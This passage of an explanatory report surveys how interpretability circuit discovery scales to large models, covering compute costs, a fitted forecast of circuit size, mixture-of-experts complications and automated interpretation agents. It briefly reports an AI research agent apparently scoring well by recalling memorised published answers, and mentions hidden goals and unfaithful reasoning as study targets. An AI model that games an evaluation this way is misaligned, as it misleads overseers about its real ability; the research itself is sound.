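| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | Not run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

EAP is about 900 times as fast as ACDC on 200 examples, but its circuit is much less faithful. Edge Pruning takes about the same time regardless of the number of examples because it runs a fixed number of training steps.

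The methods also scale differently with model size. ACDC tests edges one at a time, at a little under 0.6 seconds per edge in GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B has about 119 times as many edges, so the same search would take 26 days even if each test took no longer. But CodeLlama-13B also has about 100 times as many parameters. If the time per test grew in proportion, the search would take about seven years on one GPU, or more than 60,000 GPU-hours. This is a rough estimate, since a small model may not use a GPU fully.

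Edge Pruning took about 1,120 GPU-hours to find each CodeLlama-13B circuit. That is far below the estimate for ACDC, but about 1,500 times what Edge Pruning needed for GPT-2 small. GPU time therefore rose much faster than the number of parameters, partly because the larger run used twice as many training steps.

Gradient scoring avoids testing each edge separately. According to Yin and colleagues, the main computation in EAP-IG is two forward passes and one backward pass per example. A larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't add passes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that scoring every MLP neuron in Pythia-1b at one token position over 400 examples took about 40 seconds with relevance patching and about two minutes with the versions that use integrated gradients.

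A fast search method is less useful if it ranks edges less accurately, as EAP-IG did on the copying task in larger Pythia models. If a fast search needs five times as many edges, work shifts from computing the circuit to interpreting it.

Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, removes the backward pass entirely. It records the model's activations once, then uses regression to find which parts' activity predicts the activity of later parts. They tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. However, regression finds dependencies between parts and doesn't directly optimise for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. For learned features, the computation required also grows with the square of the dictionary size.

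Attribution graphs are fast to compute once a dictionary exists. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph took seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B and a minute or two for Qwen-3 14B. These times are low partly because each graph covers one prompt and includes at most 7,500 features. They also exclude the work of training the dictionary (a transcoder for every layer), which can require billions of tokens of text. Few open transcoders exist for large models, and Hanna and Ameisen give this as one reason studies like theirs are scarce.

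Computing one circuit takes much less GPU time than training a model. Bayat Makou and colleagues spent about 736 GPU-hours computing 75 circuits and searching for their thresholds, or about ten GPU-hours per circuit. Training one copy of each of the same five models took 16,030 GPU-hours in total, according to Biderman and colleagues. The two figures may refer to different processors, but the gap is large. Computing a single circuit is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a developer that can train a frontier model.

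### Extending the Pythia trend to larger models

The Pythia copying circuits offer the most direct way to attempt a forecast. The calculation below is arithmetic on five data points, not a published scaling law. It takes the circuit that set the ACDC threshold in each model and fits a straight line to the logarithm of its edge count against the logarithm of the graph's edge count. The result is

C ≈ 18.4 · E^0.4425

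where C is the number of edges in the circuit and E is the number in the graph. A graph with ten times as many edges would have a circuit with about 2.8 times as many. The fit explains 93% of the variation (r² = 0.93). A fit against parameter count explains only 30%, using the exact counts in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026).

To apply the formula to a larger model, we have to count its edges the same way. With one input per head, CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, has about 1.32 million edges, and Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 13.4 million. The formula then predicts copying circuits of about 9,400 edges in CodeLlama-13B and 26,000 in Chinchilla.

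Small changes to the method greatly alter these predictions. The next table adds a fit that uses the circuit sizes at a shared ACDC threshold of 0.00063.

| What the fit uses | Slope | r² | Prediction for CodeLlama-13B's shape | Prediction for Chinchilla's shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph edges, each model's own threshold | 0.44 | 0.93 | 9,400 | 26,000 |
| Graph edges, shared threshold | 0.29 | 0.94 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
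| Parameters, each model's own threshold | 0.35 | 0.30 | 4,600 | 8,200 |

Using a shared threshold slightly improves the fit to the five points but cuts the prediction for Chinchilla by more than half, so the high r² is weak evidence that the fit holds outside the range of the data. Chinchilla's graph has 166 times as many edges as the largest graph in the fit, and two of the five models have identical graphs. Even if the first fit has the right form, its 95% prediction range for Chinchilla is about 4,400 to 155,000 edges.

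Edge Pruning found circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges in CodeLlama-13B. It used a finer graph with three inputs per head, for which the formula predicts about 15,000 edges, at least ten times as many as it found. But this doesn't refute the formula, because the task, the discovery method and the stopping rule also changed.

The task alone can change circuit size. In Pythia-1b, at the same ACDC threshold, the copying circuit has 941 edges, while the circuits for subject-verb agreement average 151. Agreement circuits also don't grow with the computational graph the way copying circuits do. A forecast for one task therefore can't be applied to circuits in general.

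### Frontier models may not fit the formula

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the number of layers and heads, so outside researchers can't calculate the graph size used in the formula. A leaked or announced parameter count isn't enough, because a model with more parameters can have fewer edges. For example, Pythia-1b has fewer edges than Pythia-410m.

Many large models also use a mixture of experts. Instead of one MLP in each layer, such a model has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Its total parameter count can therefore be many times the number active for any one token. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion per token.

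This model has 94 layers, each with 64 attention heads and 128 experts, and the router picks eight experts for each token. The number of nodes depends on how researchers treat the experts:

- **One node for all the experts in a layer:** 6,110 nodes in total.
- **One node for each expert:** 18,048 nodes in total.
- **Only the experts active for one token:** 6,768 nodes.

None of these is wrong, but they would give different fractional sizes for the same circuit. The router may also send tokens from different prompts for the same task to different experts, so a circuit that covers the whole task could need more experts than any single prompt uses. The choice of expert is part of the computation, so a method that held the router's choices fixed would leave out why each expert was chosen, just as attribution graphs leave out why a head attends where it does.

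The parameter fit, which was already weak, would predict about 12,400 edges for this model from its total parameters and 5,500 from its active ones. We can't determine from the Pythia models which parameter count to use, because all their parameters are active for every token.

### How long it takes to read a circuit

Interpreting a circuit means finding out what its parts do and checking the explanation with experiments. Researchers seldom record how long this takes, and the few available figures cover different kinds of work.

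Nanda, a co-author but not a main contributor, described the project on Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit as a "many month manual slog". He also said that the model's size made the engineering painful, although the standard techniques continued to work. The months therefore include building tools and trying to interpret what the heads represent, as well as reading the finished list of 45 parts.

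In 2025, Anthropic gave a much shorter time for attribution graphs, reporting that a circuit took a few hours of human effort to understand, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A frontier model may process thousands of words before it answers, so each prompt could take far longer to interpret.

In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, a circuit took about a day to explain, even though the finished circuit could have fewer than ten edges. A tiny circuit can therefore take longer to explain than an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes. This is probably because Gao and colleagues tried to account for every connection, while a researcher reading an attribution graph groups similar features and follows the main paths.

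A circuit that is faithful enough to be useful can be too large to read. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their typical GPT-2 small circuits had too many edges to fit in a diagram. The two they could draw had only about 70 edges each and worked less well. The one for gendered pronouns was right on 55% of prompts.

The time it takes to interpret a circuit may depend more on how many distinct jobs its parts do than on how many parts it has. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collected six circuits that earlier researchers had explained by hand and sorted into groups.

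| Circuit | Groups | Attention heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity tracking in Llama-7B | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| IOI in GPT-2 small | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| IOI in Pythia-160m | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Greater-Than in GPT-2 small | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Acronyms in GPT-2 small | 3 | 8 | 0 |

In the entity-tracking task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. The circuit has 64 heads, by far the most in the table, but they fall into only four groups. If a larger model mostly adds heads with the same functions as existing ones, the explanation could stay short while the circuit grows. The six tasks differ too much to show that this happens.

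A short explanation can also hide parts that don't fit it. In the Pythia-160m IOI circuit, earlier researchers had labelled head 6 in layer 2 a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They found several similar mismatches in the entity-tracking circuit. Researchers still have to check every head in a group, and that work grows with circuit size.

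### Automated reading

Language models can do some of this work. In the simplest approach, researchers give a model the results of fixed experiments, such as the text that most strongly activates a feature, and ask it to label the feature. Researchers can also use a written rule instead of a language model. Hanna and Ameisen searched for rhyme features by looking for short tokens that mostly began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. Most of the features this rule found were relevant, but it missed many others.

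Haklay and colleagues built a more independent system, using Claude Opus 4.1 as a research agent. They gave it a known circuit and 20 prompts for the task. For each part of the circuit, the agent repeated three steps:

1. It examined the results of the previous experiments.
2. It proposed three to five explanations for them.
3. It chose new experiments, such as patching the part's output on prompts it had written itself.

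A later step grouped parts with similar explanations. The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls per part. At that rate, the 45 parts identified in Chinchilla would take about 640 calls. Automation could therefore replace months of human work with computation that grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, as long as the explanations are right.

A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether each explanation matched the one that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well but not consistently as well as the humans. Although it chose its own experiments, it was no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass.

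The agent may have scored well by recalling published answers. All the circuits had appeared in papers, and Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the findings for at least one task. For others, it could guess a part's role from superficial clues without relying on the experiments. An agent could not recall a published explanation for a newly discovered circuit in a frontier model, so these scores may overstate how well it would do there. More capable models may be better at research, but they may also have been trained on more text about these circuits.

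Agreement with humans is an imperfect standard, as the mislabelled head in Pythia-160m shows. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a human answer. Researchers can check an explanation in which two parts do the same job by seeing whether one part can replace the other. This could work in a model of any size, although Haklay and colleagues present it only as an initial step.

### The number of behaviours to explain

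The number of behaviours to explain could matter more than the growth of any one circuit. Under the first fit, the copying circuit would be about ten times as large in a model of Chinchilla's shape as in Pythia-1.4b. Going from 10 behaviours to 10,000 would multiply the number of circuits by 1,000.

Nobody has a list of all the behaviours of a frontier model, and their number depends on how finely researchers divide them up. Arithmetic could be one behaviour or several, since the circuit in Llama3-8B needs more heads for multiplication than for addition. Larger models also do things that smaller ones can't, so researchers have more behaviours to explain as well as more parts.

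An explanation of one behaviour doesn't necessarily cover a related one. Qwen-3 14B anticipates the word "accountant" and writes "an" before it, but Hanna and Ameisen found little such planning when it completes rhyming couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line to point to a different rhyme, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it were no better a lead-in to that rhyme than the original words had been.

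Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, depending on how difficult a task is, how often it occurs in training and how much it affects the training loss. If so, researchers would have to look for planning in each kind of task rather than explain it once.

Some circuits share parts. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI and Colored Objects circuits have about 78% of their heads in common. If every new task took only 22% as much work to interpret as the first, 100 tasks would take about as much work as 23 tasks whose circuits share nothing. The total would still grow with each task, and we don't know whether unrelated tasks share as much as these two do.

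Important behaviours may also be harder to study as circuits, because most methods start from a particular next token, such as "Mary". A hidden goal might influence many answers without determining any single token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the model's activity that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request. Researchers would first have to find that direction for each behaviour.

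How many behaviours researchers need to cover depends on their purpose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish pragmatic work, which targets particular safety interventions, from ambitious work, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. A particular intervention might require covering only a handful of behaviours chosen in advance. For complete understanding, the number of behaviours has no obvious limit, and compute starts to matter again. At ten GPU-hours per circuit, extracting about 1,600 circuits would take as much compute as training the five Pythia models.

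### Do results from small models transfer?

Nanda concluded from the Chinchilla project that work on small models is "just fine" and is valuable because experiments give results much faster. The techniques had worked at 70 billion parameters, and the circuit's messiness didn't seem specific to large models. He guessed that circuits are messy at every scale, in which case researchers can study the problem in small models.

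Other evidence supports him. The IOI circuit follows similar steps across the Pythia models, and circuits for multi-step reasoning look alike in Gemma-2 2B and Claude. If a large model uses a familiar mechanism, researchers can begin with a good hypothesis instead of an unlabelled graph, which would make the circuit easier to read even if it had more parts.

The argument for studying large models directly is that small models lack some of their behaviours, such as the reliable choice of "an" in the largest Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen also wanted to study unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They couldn't, because Qwen-3 14B and smaller models struggle with tasks that complex. When a small model lacks a behaviour, researchers have no circuit to transfer from it to a larger model.

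Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Research on small models can narrow that gap for behaviours that small and large models share, but it can't show whether a larger model has added a second mechanism for the same task. A useful check is to predict the effect of an intervention in the large model before carrying it out. Merullo and colleagues did something similar when they used the IOI account from GPT-2 small to correct GPT-2 medium's mistakes on Colored Objects. Testing a frontier model this way would require access to its internal activations, which outside researchers usually lack for closed models.
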